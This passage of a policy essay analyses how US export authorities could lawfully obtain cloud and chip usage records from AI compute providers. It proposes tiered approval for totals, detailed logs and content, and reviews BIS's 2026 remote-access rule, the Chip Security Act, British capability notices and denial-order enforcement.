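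The Court refused to exempt short periods, so if the Constitution protects a type of record, an agency can't avoid the warrant requirement by asking for only two hours of it. Congress should therefore make the level of approval depend mainly on the type of record and much less on the number of days requested.

### A hearing for the company that holds the records

A cloud provider may have rights of its own even when its customer has none. Los Angeles used to require hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, dates of stay and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records on demand, by five votes to four, because the city could punish owners for refusing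 without first letting them object before a neutral decision-maker. Surveillance targets do not get this chance to object, which is called pre-compliance review.

The requirement is easy to meet. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, without probable cause to think anyone has broken a rule, and a hearing takes place only if the hotel objects. The Court also left the duty to keep the records in place. By analogy, BIS could order a cloud provider to keep usage logs for a year and demand some of them by subpoena. If the provider did not object, BIS could have them the same day.

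Keeping the duty to store records matters because companies can otherwise redesign their systems so that they have no records to hand over. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. A cloud provider needs invoices to get paid, but it could stop keeping hourly logs.

The robbery case is also some evidence that companies resist police requests. The police at first wanted further data on all 19 phones and settled for nine because Google insisted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought this showed what was wrong with the warrant, since a company had set the limit and no judge had approved the officers' choices.

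Pre-compliance review protects the provider's interests, and it protects the customer's only when the two coincide. This is a bigger problem with AI clouds than with Google, which has specialist lawyers and a reputation with its users to protect. A small neocloud that needs BIS's goodwill to get its next shipment of chips may hand over whatever officials ask for. A hyperscaler that builds its own models may not fight hard to protect a customer that is also a rival.

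### Are AI clouds closely regulated?

The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant or a prior hearing in "closely regulated" industries, because people who enter such a business know that inspectors will come. It has recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. The Court rejected Los Angeles's argument that hotels belonged on the list, because running a hotel poses no comparable danger to the public and most of the rules for hotels also apply to many other businesses. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as narrowing the exception generally.

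The best argument for adding AI clouds is that they resemble gun dealers. Both supply something that can do great harm in the wrong hands, and the government already controls who may buy advanced chips abroad. A company that rents out only such chips knows about these controls when it enters the business.

Most clouds host shops, hospitals and payroll systems as well as AI, and few of the rules they follow are specific to AI. An exception for "cloud computing" would therefore cover a large part of the economy. A narrower one, for data centres above a certain number of advanced chips, would be more plausible once Congress had passed detailed rules for them. In 2026 the case for an exception looks weak. Even in a closely regulated industry, surprise inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit when officials come and what they look at. A power to read any customer's logs at any time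 would probably fail that test.

BIS can get records on exported chips more easily, because it can make access to them a condition of export approval, as it does for the validated data centres. The Fourth Amendment also generally doesn't protect foreigners' property abroad, so a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia could not rely on the hotel case. An American provider could rely on it even for records about foreign customers, because the records belong to the provider.

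### Usage figures and encrypted content

According to Lu, the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect cloud usage figures, such as how much compute a customer bought and when, because providers record them in the ordinary course of business. It probably does protect the customer's encrypted content, including training data and models.

Lu gives encryption a central role. The three largest cloud providers all let customers keep their own encryption keys. They also sell confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware processes the data so that even the cloud's operator can't read it. A customer who pays for this has plainly tried to keep the data private, much like someone who locks a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy, since it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the law had not protected.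 Lu answers that outsiders can work out a foreign language but not a good key.

A government can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by requiring a cloud provider to do the search. A private company may search its own systems, but if the law compels it to search, courts may treat it as an agent of the government. Courts have addressed this mainly in cases about images of child abuse. Platforms must report the images they find, but the law doesn't require them to search, so most appeals courts that have considered the question do not treat them as government agents. The 2024 draft rule didn't compel searches either, because it required reports only of training runs that a provider already knew about. A duty to scan customers' training data for dangerous material would probably make the provider a government agent.

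*Chatrie*, decided after Lu's article appeared, strengthens one half of her argument. The majority said users reasonably regard emails, documents and photographs as their own even on a company's servers, and did not ask whether they were encrypted. A start-up that forgot to turn on encryption should therefore not lose its protection. The ruling applies less clearly to a company's model weights than to a person's photographs, but a company regards its weights as its own at least as strongly as a person does their photographs.

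Chip records may be protected even if they are not content. The Supreme Court protects location records, which are not content in the way a letter is, because of what they reveal. Detailed chip readings can also reveal a lot, including model weights in the attacks that Gargiulo and Kulp cite. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court ruled that measuring the heat coming from a house was a search. A data centre gets less protection than a home, but an agency could hardly treat a reading that exposes model weights as an ordinary business record.

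Lu's distinction therefore works well for invoices and weights but badly for the detailed logs that fall between them. A monthly total and a second-by-second power trace deserve different treatment, even though both are "usage figures".

Her First Amendment argument is another reason to keep reports simple. The government can usually make companies disclose plain facts, such as how many chips a customer used. But requiring a provider to say whether it thinks a model is dangerous may count as compelled speech, which courts examine more strictly.

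### European courts on prior review

European judges have more directly addressed who must approve access and when. Their cases concern personal communications data, so the rulings wouldn't automatically cover a company's chip hours, but the reasoning applies quite well.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic under the law that applied before the double lock. The court accepted bulk interception in principle but found a violation of the right to privacy, partly because a minister had authorised the interception. It held that a body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must approve such a programme at the start. It also doubted that collecting data about messages is always less intrusive than collecting their content.

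*Prokuratuur* (2021), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, arose from an Estonian theft case in which investigators had obtained the suspect's phone and location records with the approval of the public prosecutor's office. The court held that access to data revealing so much about a person's private life requires prior review by a court or an independent administrative body, except in urgent cases, when the review must follow quickly. The prosecutor's office could not conduct this review because it directed the investigation and would argue the case at trial. Like the American judges in *Chatrie*, the court refused to relax its conditions for requests that covered only a short period.

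By that standard, a senior BIS official could not approve requests from BIS investigators. The British officials who approve requests for communications data would probably qualify, because they work for the oversight office, not the police.

The EU court relaxed the requirement for prior review in *La Quadrature du Net* (2024). The case concerned a French agency that warns people who share copyrighted films and music online. Rights holders give the agency the internet addresses of suspected offenders, and the agency asks internet companies for the names. The court held that the agency could do this without prior review for each name. It reasoned that matching a name to an address reveals little, provided that companies store the data so that nobody can combine them with records of the person's other online activity.

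The agency loses this freedom if the same person keeps offending after two warnings. A court or an independent body must then review the case before officials again connect the person's name with the titles of the works, because a list of films can reveal someone's politics or sexuality. That review may not be fully automated. An independent body must also check the agency's data system regularly.

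American law would usually give the provider a hearing only if it objected, whereas the EU court requires review before the government can access revealing data, even if no one objects. The European rule is better for customers because it does not depend on a provider's willingness to fight for them.

### Three levels of approval

Both the European cases and the trouble with Lu's distinction suggest setting the check by how much a record reveals:

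| Record | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | A customer used 4 million chip hours between January and June | No approval for each report; an outside reviewer samples how officials use them |
| Detailed logs of a named customer | Hourly use, readings from individual chips, who logged in | Independent approval first, with a chance for the provider to object |
| Content | Code, training data, model weights, users' conversations | A judge's warrant |

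Suppose a biotechnology firm normally rents a few hundred chips, but a provider reports that it used 10,000 for three months. A BIS analyst writes down why this looks odd and asks for the firm's hourly logs. An official outside the Commerce Department sees that the request covers all the firm's accounts back to 2023 and limits it to those three months. The logs show steady use day and night, which suggests training. If BIS also has evidence that a banned Chinese company secretly paid the bill, it can ask a judge for permission to examine the model.

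The judge should approve each new step separately. In the robbery case, the warrant let officers choose for themselves which phones to look at more closely and which users to identify. Likewise, a warrant to inspect training data should not let investigators move on to the chatbot's conversations just because something in the data interested them.

For totals, the reviewer would look for misuse inside the agency, such as an analyst who looked up a company before buying its shares. BIS would have to log every search of the reports and the reason for it, so that the reviewer had a complete record to sample. If BIS wanted totals for ever shorter periods, they would become equivalent to detailed logs, so a total for one hour should need the same approval as an hourly log.

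Congress would have to decide where to place the official who approves requests for records. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the President could probably dismiss the head of an executive-branch approval office at will. Magistrate judges would be better protected from dismissal because the federal courts appoint them, and they already handle warrants. They would need technical advisers, because a judge who doesn't know what software can infer from power readings taken once a second may think a request for them is harmless.

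In an emergency, such as an ongoing theft of model weights, BIS could obtain the logs at once and apply for approval within a day or two. If the approver refused, BIS would have to delete the logs. The Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* that its ruling casts no doubt on warrantless searches in real emergencies.

### Too slow and too many

The wait for approval is rarely a serious problem when monitoring a training run, though investigators will object to it. The Dutch committee usually decides within a week, about 8% of a 90-day run, and the British officials aim to settle the most urgent requests within hours. The provider can also preserve the logs until the decision, so the agency loses no evidence.

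Twice-yearly reports cause a much longer delay than approval does. A 90-day run that began in early January would end in early April, and the total would reach BIS in July at the earliest. Such reports help an agency find out who has trained large models and check what companies said about it, but they come too late to stop a run. To do that, the agency needs prompt notice when a customer passes a threshold.

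The volume of approvals also depends on the reporting threshold. Suppose that 300 customers are large enough to report and BIS requests detailed logs on a tenth of them each year. One official could handle those 30 requests part-time. If the threshold fell until the reports covered 30,000 customers, there would be 3,000 requests a year, or about 12 every working day. That is still only 1% of the number the British officials decided in 2024. The customer and request numbers are invented, but they suggest that volume is a poor reason to skip approval for detailed logs. Volume does justify not requiring approval for totals, since at the lower threshold the approver would have 60,000 of them to read each year.

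The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may find even this hard. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and they want private firms to do much of the checking. An approval office would need its own budget so that it doesn't compete with investigators for funds.

Even totals can expose a company's plans, and a later reviewer can't undo a leak, so privacy advocates and companies will argue that totals deserve more protection. This is a fair criticism of sampling, but prior approval would not help much either, because leaks usually happen after an agency has lawfully obtained the data. Rounding the figures, letting fewer people see them and deleting them after a few years would reduce the harm more.

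Critics may also doubt that an official who rarely refuses a request is a real check, though the British officials send many requests back for more work. A more serious problem is that the customer has no say. The provider can object, but it may not know why the customer needed so many chips, which the customer could perhaps explain in one email. The agency should therefore tell the customer about a request for detailed logs unless it convinces the approver that a warning would let the customer destroy evidence or escape. That exception would cover many cases, but not a university that exceeded its usual budget.

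Encryption causes a different problem for the third level, because a warrant served on the provider produces only scrambled data if the customer uses confidential computing and keeps its own keys. The government might want to force providers to build a way to decrypt it. Lu argues that this would violate the First Amendment, because computer code can be a form of speech and the provider would have to contradict its own promises to customers. Courts haven't settled the question. Apple raised it in 2016 when the FBI wanted help opening a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court fully resolved the dispute. Some judges distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool may well be the second kind.

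The practical objection to built-in government access is stronger than the constitutional one, because such access would weaken security for every customer, including the AI companies whose weights the government wants to keep from foreign spies. A judge can instead order the developer, which holds the encryption keys, to produce the material. The order would alert the developer, so investigators would need to preserve what they could beforehand, but it would also let the developer, which has the most to lose, argue its case.

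## Changing what chips and cloud providers must report

An agency that wants detailed logs on 30 companies can make 30 requests, and an independent official can refuse any of them. The agency could instead change its reporting rule so that cloud providers send hourly figures for every large customer. It would then have the logs without making any requests that the official could refuse.

Switching from two totals a year to hourly reports would increase the figures the agency receives for each customer from two to 8,760 a year. If 300 customers are large enough to report, the yearly count would rise from 600 to about 2.6 million. Thirty separate requests, each for three months of one customer's hourly logs, would produce only about 65,000.

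Hourly figures also reveal how a company works. Two totals show roughly how much it spends on computing, while a year of hourly figures shows which nights and holidays its systems were busy, how often it abandoned experiments, and how long it usually waits between finishing a large training run and releasing a model. Anyone who knew that interval could make a good guess at the next release date.

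### What a rule change can alter

Frequency is one of five settings that matter:

- The threshold decides how many customers appear in the reports. Lowering it from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would add start-ups and university labs.
- The frequency decides whether the agency sees a yearly budget or a daily routine.
- The fields are the facts in each report. Adding the name of the person who logged in turns a company record into a personal one.
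- Coverage decides which kinds of company must report, such as chip resellers or foreign data centres.
- Access rules decide who may search the reports, and for what purpose.

Small changes to reporting requirements can combine to produce a large increase in the data collected. Suppose BIS collects three facts about each of 300 customers twice a year, or 1,800 entries a year. It then lowers the threshold so that 3,000 customers qualify, asks for monthly reports, and doubles the number of facts. It now collects 216,000 entries a year, 120 times as many, although each step might have looked modest compared with the one before.

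A change in access adds no data, so outsiders can easily miss it. The NSA's alert list, which the surveillance court addressed in 2009, used phone records the agency was already collecting.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrowed that exemption considerably.

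A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip like NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, scores:

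1,000 × 16 = 16,000

The limit is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips. At 40% utilization, these chips would take about 386 days to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. So the rule covers customers far smaller than the leading developers. The limit is fixed, so when chips with twice the rating become standard, 375 will reach it.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Singapore, each site supplies 6.4 million units, which is below the limit, but together they supply 12.8 million.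 A customer that split its work between unconnected clouds would probably escape this calculation. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, so the definition may affect how companies build their networks.

The rule also makes some exemptions conditional on reports. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt from the data-centre limit on a similar condition, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

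Exporters and data centres must check who owns their customers. Data centres must keep checking after the chips arrive, because they need a licence if they later start supplying Chinese companies above the limit. These rules don't require hourly logs, but they give data centres a reason to create detailed customer records, which a later rule could require them to hand over.

### Comments after the fact

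The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were supplying Chinese companies above the limit before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain the licence they need to continue. They can object to the 12 million limit, but BIS doesn't have to respond before they must comply.

BIS had good reason to restrict exports without warning, because suppliers given two months' notice could have rushed chips to data centres with Chinese customers. That reason is much weaker for a reporting duty, since a company gains little by using its chips faster before reporting begins. BIS could have imposed the licence requirement immediately and consulted on what companies should report before making them report it. In January 2024, using different legal powers, it proposed identity checks for cloud customers and took comments before deciding.

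It is also unclear who could best explain the limit of 12 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so an overseer who could question only BIS might never learn why they chose that number.

### The exemption from administrative law

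Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts strike down unreasonable ones. Sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code do not apply to work under the Export Control Reform Act.

Section 553 requires agencies to consult the public before making a rule. Sections 554 to 558 deal mainly with hearings and licences, and sections 701 to 706 let people ask a court to review an agency's decision. The only exceptions concern penalties. Section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, is not on the list, but the export law's own confidentiality rules still apply.

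A company can argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but little else. It generally can't argue that BIS ignored the evidence or picked a poor threshold. This limit matters for the remote-access rule, which also makes claims about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable", but a company may have trouble getting a court to review them.

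The same section requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, and to explain why. It sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to block the change.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this freedom to reverse itself quickly. On 30 September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to some of their affiliates, so exporters had to check more closely who owned their customers. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, citing the exemption as authority to act without consulting anyone first.

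BIS acknowledged in the same notice that the Paperwork Reduction Act still applies to it, so the White House budget office must approve a new reporting duty. In an emergency, that office can waive the Act's own comment periods for up to 180 days.

BIS can also add duties through licence terms. Its conditions for some chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require buyers to screen their users to prevent unauthorised remote access. A condition that applied to fewer than ten companies might not need the budget office's approval.

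### The Chip Security Act's mechanisms

Congress may soon give the Commerce Department another set of rules to write and revise. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a way of showing that nobody has diverted them to China or another forbidden destination. Huizenga's text allows several kinds:

- inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that all its chips are accounted for
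- location checks based on response times
- any other method that Commerce finds reliable

Reporting requirements can differ greatly in how much information they reveal. A signed statement twice a year gives the government one fact about a whole building, while an hourly location check on every chip produces a detailed log. Commerce could require either, and could vary the requirements by region and company.

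Commerce would have to report its plans to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law, publish a proposed rule within 270 days and finish it within a year. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Reporting only failures is sensible because BIS would learn about suspicious chips without receiving a stream of data about all the others. The bill's separate power to record every exported chip's location and user would undo much of that benefit.

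After two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce would have to assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms, considering the cost, the effect on the chips' performance and the risk of new security vulnerabilities. It could then require the improvements, but would have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

The text requires a published proposal for the first rule but not for these later improvements. For those, Commerce must consult the public in whatever way it thinks appropriate and report to Congress. A later change could be much more intrusive than the original rule and still go through fewer steps. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis before waiving a requirement, but the text sets no waiting period for adding a requirement.

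### Back doors and kill switches

Many people worry most that someone could use the mechanisms to control a chip. In August 2025 NVIDIA argued that a built-in kill switch, which would let an outsider turn a chip off, would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had questioned the company about possible back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. If foreign buyers believed that the US government could disable their data centres, some would choose Chinese chips.

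The sponsors answer this in the bill, which does not direct Commerce to require anything that would hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or seriously weaken its cybersecurity. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks.

This answer is good but incomplete. A location check only has to send a signed reply, so it doesn't need any control over what the chip does. Most of the bill is about proving where a chip is, which a kill switch can't do. But telling Commerce that it doesn't have to require a kill switch doesn't forbid it from requiring one. The later assessments must also consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and a remote off switch is one of them. Congress could settle this by replacing "direct" with "permit".

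### Notices to companies in Britain

British law requires a judge's approval before the government orders a company to change its systems. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister can order a telecoms company to keep communications data for up to a year. The minister can also use a technical capability notice to order a company to build or maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company itself applied.

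The minister must first consult the company and consider the cost, the number of users affected and whether the change is technically feasible. A judicial commissioner then decides whether to approve the notice. The company can ask for a review, in which a technical board examines feasibility and cost and a commissioner examines proportionality. The minister can confirm the notice only with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval.

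In 2024 Parliament added a duty that is closer to a reporting rule. The government can require a company to give notice before making specified changes that would reduce its ability to help investigators, such as introducing stronger encryption. A minister can impose this duty without a judge's approval because it gives the government no power to stop the change. Companies objected that the duty would delay security improvements and give ministers time to prepare an order against them.

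BIS might want a similar duty for cloud providers, so that they couldn't quietly stop keeping hourly logs. A duty limited to changes in record-keeping would be reasonable, but one that covered encryption would involve officials in every security upgrade.

Apple's dispute with the British government shows how much one notice can affect. Apple's iCloud storage service has an optional setting that leaves only the user with the keys to most of the stored data. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such data, including that of users abroad. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain later that month and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

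The US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the press reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users.

If these reports are correct, a judicial commissioner must have approved an order that affected users around the world, and American pressure did more to narrow it than the commissioner did. The law forbids a company to reveal a notice without permission, which made good scrutiny harder because independent engineers couldn't examine the plan. Publishing a proposed change to chip reporting wouldn't alert a suspect, so the government could let engineers look for flaws in it before anyone approves it.

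### Which changes need approval first

Requiring an independent body's prior approval is easier to justify for rule changes than for individual requests, because rule changes are rarer and a bad one does more harm. In the earlier invented example, approval prevented an expected harm of 1 per request. A rule change that exposed 300 customers' logs could do 300 times as much harm, so at the same rates approval would prevent an expected harm of 300. Even if approving the change were 100 times as burdensome as approving one request, a burden of 30 in the same units, the net benefit would be 270.

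The official outside Commerce who approves requests for detailed logs could also approve these changes:

- reports frequent enough to turn totals into logs, for instance more than once a month
- new fields that identify individuals or reveal what kind of work a chip is doing
- a lower threshold or wider coverage that adds more than a tenth to the number of customers in the reports
- access for another agency, or searches for a new purpose
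- anything that lets an outsider send commands to a chip or that weakens its encryption

The exact cut-offs are debatable, but the rule should state them in numbers so that BIS can't decide for itself that a change is minor. The approver should also compare each proposal with the original rule, not only the latest version. Otherwise BIS could end up requiring hourly reports through a series of small changes.

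BIS could make other changes immediately, such as adopting a new file format, rounding figures more, shortening the storage period or raising a threshold, and have a reviewer examine them later. Changes that reduce the data should still be reviewed, because an agency could raise a threshold to spare a favoured company or remove the field that records its own analysts' searches.

As chips get faster, more customers cross a fixed threshold. The approver could agree in advance to a formula that ties the threshold to the world's supply of computing power, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for their own thresholds. BIS could then apply the formula every year without asking again.

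BIS would object that smugglers adapt quickly. If it found them faking location replies, it might want an extra reading from every chip that week. An emergency change could take effect immediately and lapse after 30 days unless approved. If the approver refused, BIS would have to delete the extra data. BIS could also ask for the new reading only from suspicious sites, through ordinary requests, while the approver considered the wider change.

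BIS should take public comments before it proposes a change to the approver, because companies know which demands are unworkable. But public comment is not enough on its own, because BIS judges its own proposal and a university lab that rents a few hundred chips is unlikely to notice the comment process.

Congress would have to create the approval requirement, since existing law lets BIS avoid most outside checks on its rules. A smaller reform would add a 30-day wait after the notice the President must already give the two committees. Members could then object before a change took effect, though they would be less likely than a permanent office to study the details.

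### Technical advice for the approver

Whether a reading is harmless or revealing often depends on technical details, such as how often it is taken. A judge may see little difference between hourly power readings and ones taken every second, but Rahman and Tajdari's software could recognise training from chip readings taken once a second.

Existing overseers get technical help in several ways. The US surveillance court can appoint outside advisers for particular cases, the Dutch approval committee includes a technical expert, and Britain's Commissioner has a standing panel that advises on new technology and less intrusive methods. The Dutch arrangement seems best for rule changes, because an expert who sees every proposal can notice problems that a judge wouldn't think to ask about.

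One expert can't know every chip and cloud system, so the approver would also need a few engineers of its own. The chip makers and cloud companies know the systems best, but they have a commercial interest in the decision. NIST, the government's standards institute, has relevant expertise but belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does. Engineers from the Energy Department's national laboratories would be more independent of BIS.

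The engineers could test a proposal before the approver ruled on it. A cloud company would run some known jobs on its own chips and give the engineers only the data that the new rule would collect. The engineers would try to identify the jobs from that data. If they could tell when a training run started or what kind of model it produced, the approver should treat the data as detailed logs, whatever BIS called it. The test would take a few weeks, and the approver would have to repeat it as analysis software improved, because data that reveals little in 2026 may reveal much more two years later.

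The approver should also see the actual software settings, including which readings leave the chip and how often. After the surveillance court first ordered the phone-records collection in 2006, some NSA staff apparently read one of the order's conditions as covering only archived records, and the judges didn't find out until January 2009. An inspector could compare the approved settings with the data arriving at BIS and, within a day, spot an extra field or a shorter interval between readings.

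## Enforcement: inspections, cut-offs and penalties

Suppose a registry lists 2,000 chips at a data centre in Malaysia, and 600 of them stop responding to location checks. BIS could send inspectors to count the chips, order suppliers to stop dealing with the owner, or fine it. An inspection takes a day or two and mostly inconveniences the staff, but a cut-off can ruin a cloud company within weeks. A fine is the least urgent, because BIS can collect the same money a year later.

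### Entering a data centre

Surprise matters in chip inspections, as it does in competition investigations, where authorities arrive unannounced so that companies can't shred documents. European courts have had to decide whether a judge must approve these visits, known as dawn raids, in advance.

In 2011 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, raided the German rail company Deutsche Bahn without a court's approval. The written decision ordering the raid concerned the electricity that Deutsche Bahn supplied to rival train operators. But officials had told the inspectors about a separate suspicion involving freight terminals, which the decision did not mention. The inspectors found documents about the terminals, and the Commission then ordered two more raids.

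Deutsche Bahn argued that all three raids were unlawful because no judge had authorised them. On 18 June 2015 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument, mainly because EU courts can review a raid afterwards on both the law and the facts. It still annulled the two follow-up raids because the inspectors had found the documents improperly, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. An authority may use evidence it comes across by accident, but the law firm Steptoe describes this search as "in essence" a fishing expedition. The court could tell the difference because the Commission had to state in writing, before the first raid, what it was looking for.

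The Czech competition authority raided the bakery company Delta Pekárny in November 2003, also without a judge's approval, and fined it for not cooperating. The company challenged the fine up to the Czech Constitutional Court and lost. In October 2014 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled that the raid had violated the company's right to privacy. The Czech courts had reviewed the fine but never properly examined whether the raid was necessary, how long it lasted or how far it went.

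No judge had approved the raids on either company beforehand, but Deutsche Bahn could get a court to rule on the raids themselves. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2014), the general rule from the Czech case is that later review has to be stronger when a court has not given prior approval. Later review can also be very slow. The Czech courts eventually confirmed that the raids were legal and upheld a fine of 52.8 million koruna on three bakery companies, more than 15 years after the price-fixing, according to the legal site Mondaq.

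In *Case of BRD* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights applied the same test to a Romanian bank. The court accepted an unannounced visit by the competition authority because Romanian judges could later decide whether it had been necessary and proportionate. But it ruled against Romania over a criminal case in which investigators seized and searched two computers on a prosecutor's decision, because no court could effectively review that decision.

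Review after the fact is enough when inspectors only count a data centre's chips and read serial numbers, because a mistaken visit does little lasting harm. Copying the disks should require a judge's warrant first, because they may hold model weights or customers' conversations. A demand to the cloud provider for the same files would also require a warrant.

American law is stricter about entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an electrical and plumbing business could insist on a warrant before letting a workplace safety inspector into the area closed to customers. To get one, the inspector would have needed only a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit, not evidence that the firm had broken a rule. A judge could also issue the warrant without telling the owner. BIS could therefore pick one registered site in 20 at random each year and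 get warrants for the American ones without alerting their owners.

Most of the sites that matter for export controls are abroad, where BIS needs the host country's cooperation. In June 2025, BIS agents, accompanied by Singaporean law enforcement officials, visited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out NVIDIA chips, and interviewed its chief executive. A host government that refused such visits would limit BIS more than any American judge could, although BIS could respond by restricting exports to that country.

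### A temporary denial order, step by step

BIS's fastest way to cut off a company is a temporary denial order, which bars it from dealing in goods that fall under American export rules. Under the standard terms, other companies may not supply it or service what it already has. The eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, from the online code of federal regulations, sets out the procedure:

1. BIS asks the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, one of its own senior officials, for an order. The company takes no part and need not know about the request.
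2. BIS has to show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation.
3. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 180 days. It is public and must explain why the company had no hearing.
4. The company can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, a hearing officer who works inside the government. The order stays in force meanwhile. The judge has 10 working days to recommend an outcome, normally without a hearing.
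5. The Under Secretary, who heads BIS, has five working days to accept, change or reject the recommendation.
6. BIS can ask the Assistant Secretary to renew the order for another 180 days, or for up to a year if the violations appear to be repeated or continuing. The company can oppose this in writing and demand a hearing, which the Assistant Secretary conducts. There is no limit on the number of renewals.

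A violation can be "imminent" because it is likely, even if nobody knows when it will happen. To show that a violation is likely, BIS can rely on past conduct that was significant, deliberate or covert. This is sensible because smugglers hide their shipping dates, but it also means that one serious violation can justify an order long after it occurred.

The judge is the only independent person in the procedure but cannot decide anything. The outcome depends on two officials in the agency seeking the order. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this arrangement for Estonian prosecutors who approved their own access to phone records.

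An appeal that ended in May 2026 shows how little the judge can do. In August 2022 BIS issued an order against Hans De Geetere, a Belgian businessman, and his company, saying they had bought or tried to buy controlled goods under false pretences for forbidden users. The order expired in February 2023. Three years later they appealed, citing new evidence from the Belgian government. The Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026) records that the judge recommended dismissing the case because there was no longer an order to review, and the Under Secretary agreed. The judge added that even if BIS had been wrong, he could not have ordered it to investigate, pay costs or publish a correction.

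De Geetere's delay in appealing caused that result, but the case also exposed a weakness that could hurt even a company that appealed promptly. The judges who hear these appeals belong to the Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The department had run out of funding, so nobody processed the appeal for 83 days, from 12 February until 6 May, which is almost half the length of a 180-day order.

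Temporary orders can last for years. BIS first issued one against the Russian carrier URAL Airlines in 2022. BIS's *URAL Airlines JSC TDO Renewal Order* lists renewals in April and October 2023 and October 2024, and PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* mentions another in 2026. Since 2022, the airline has had new chances to object, but still only to the Assistant Secretary or through the same appeal.

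### The Megaspeed listing

The most prominent recent cut-off over AI chips used another power, the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending goods to a listed company. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) traces the case to 2024, when Commerce began investigating Megaspeed. Commerce asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, the month of the visit in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

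On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the companies need a licence for everything the export rules cover, and that BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will be involved in diverting chips, but did not state in the rule that any of them has done so. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

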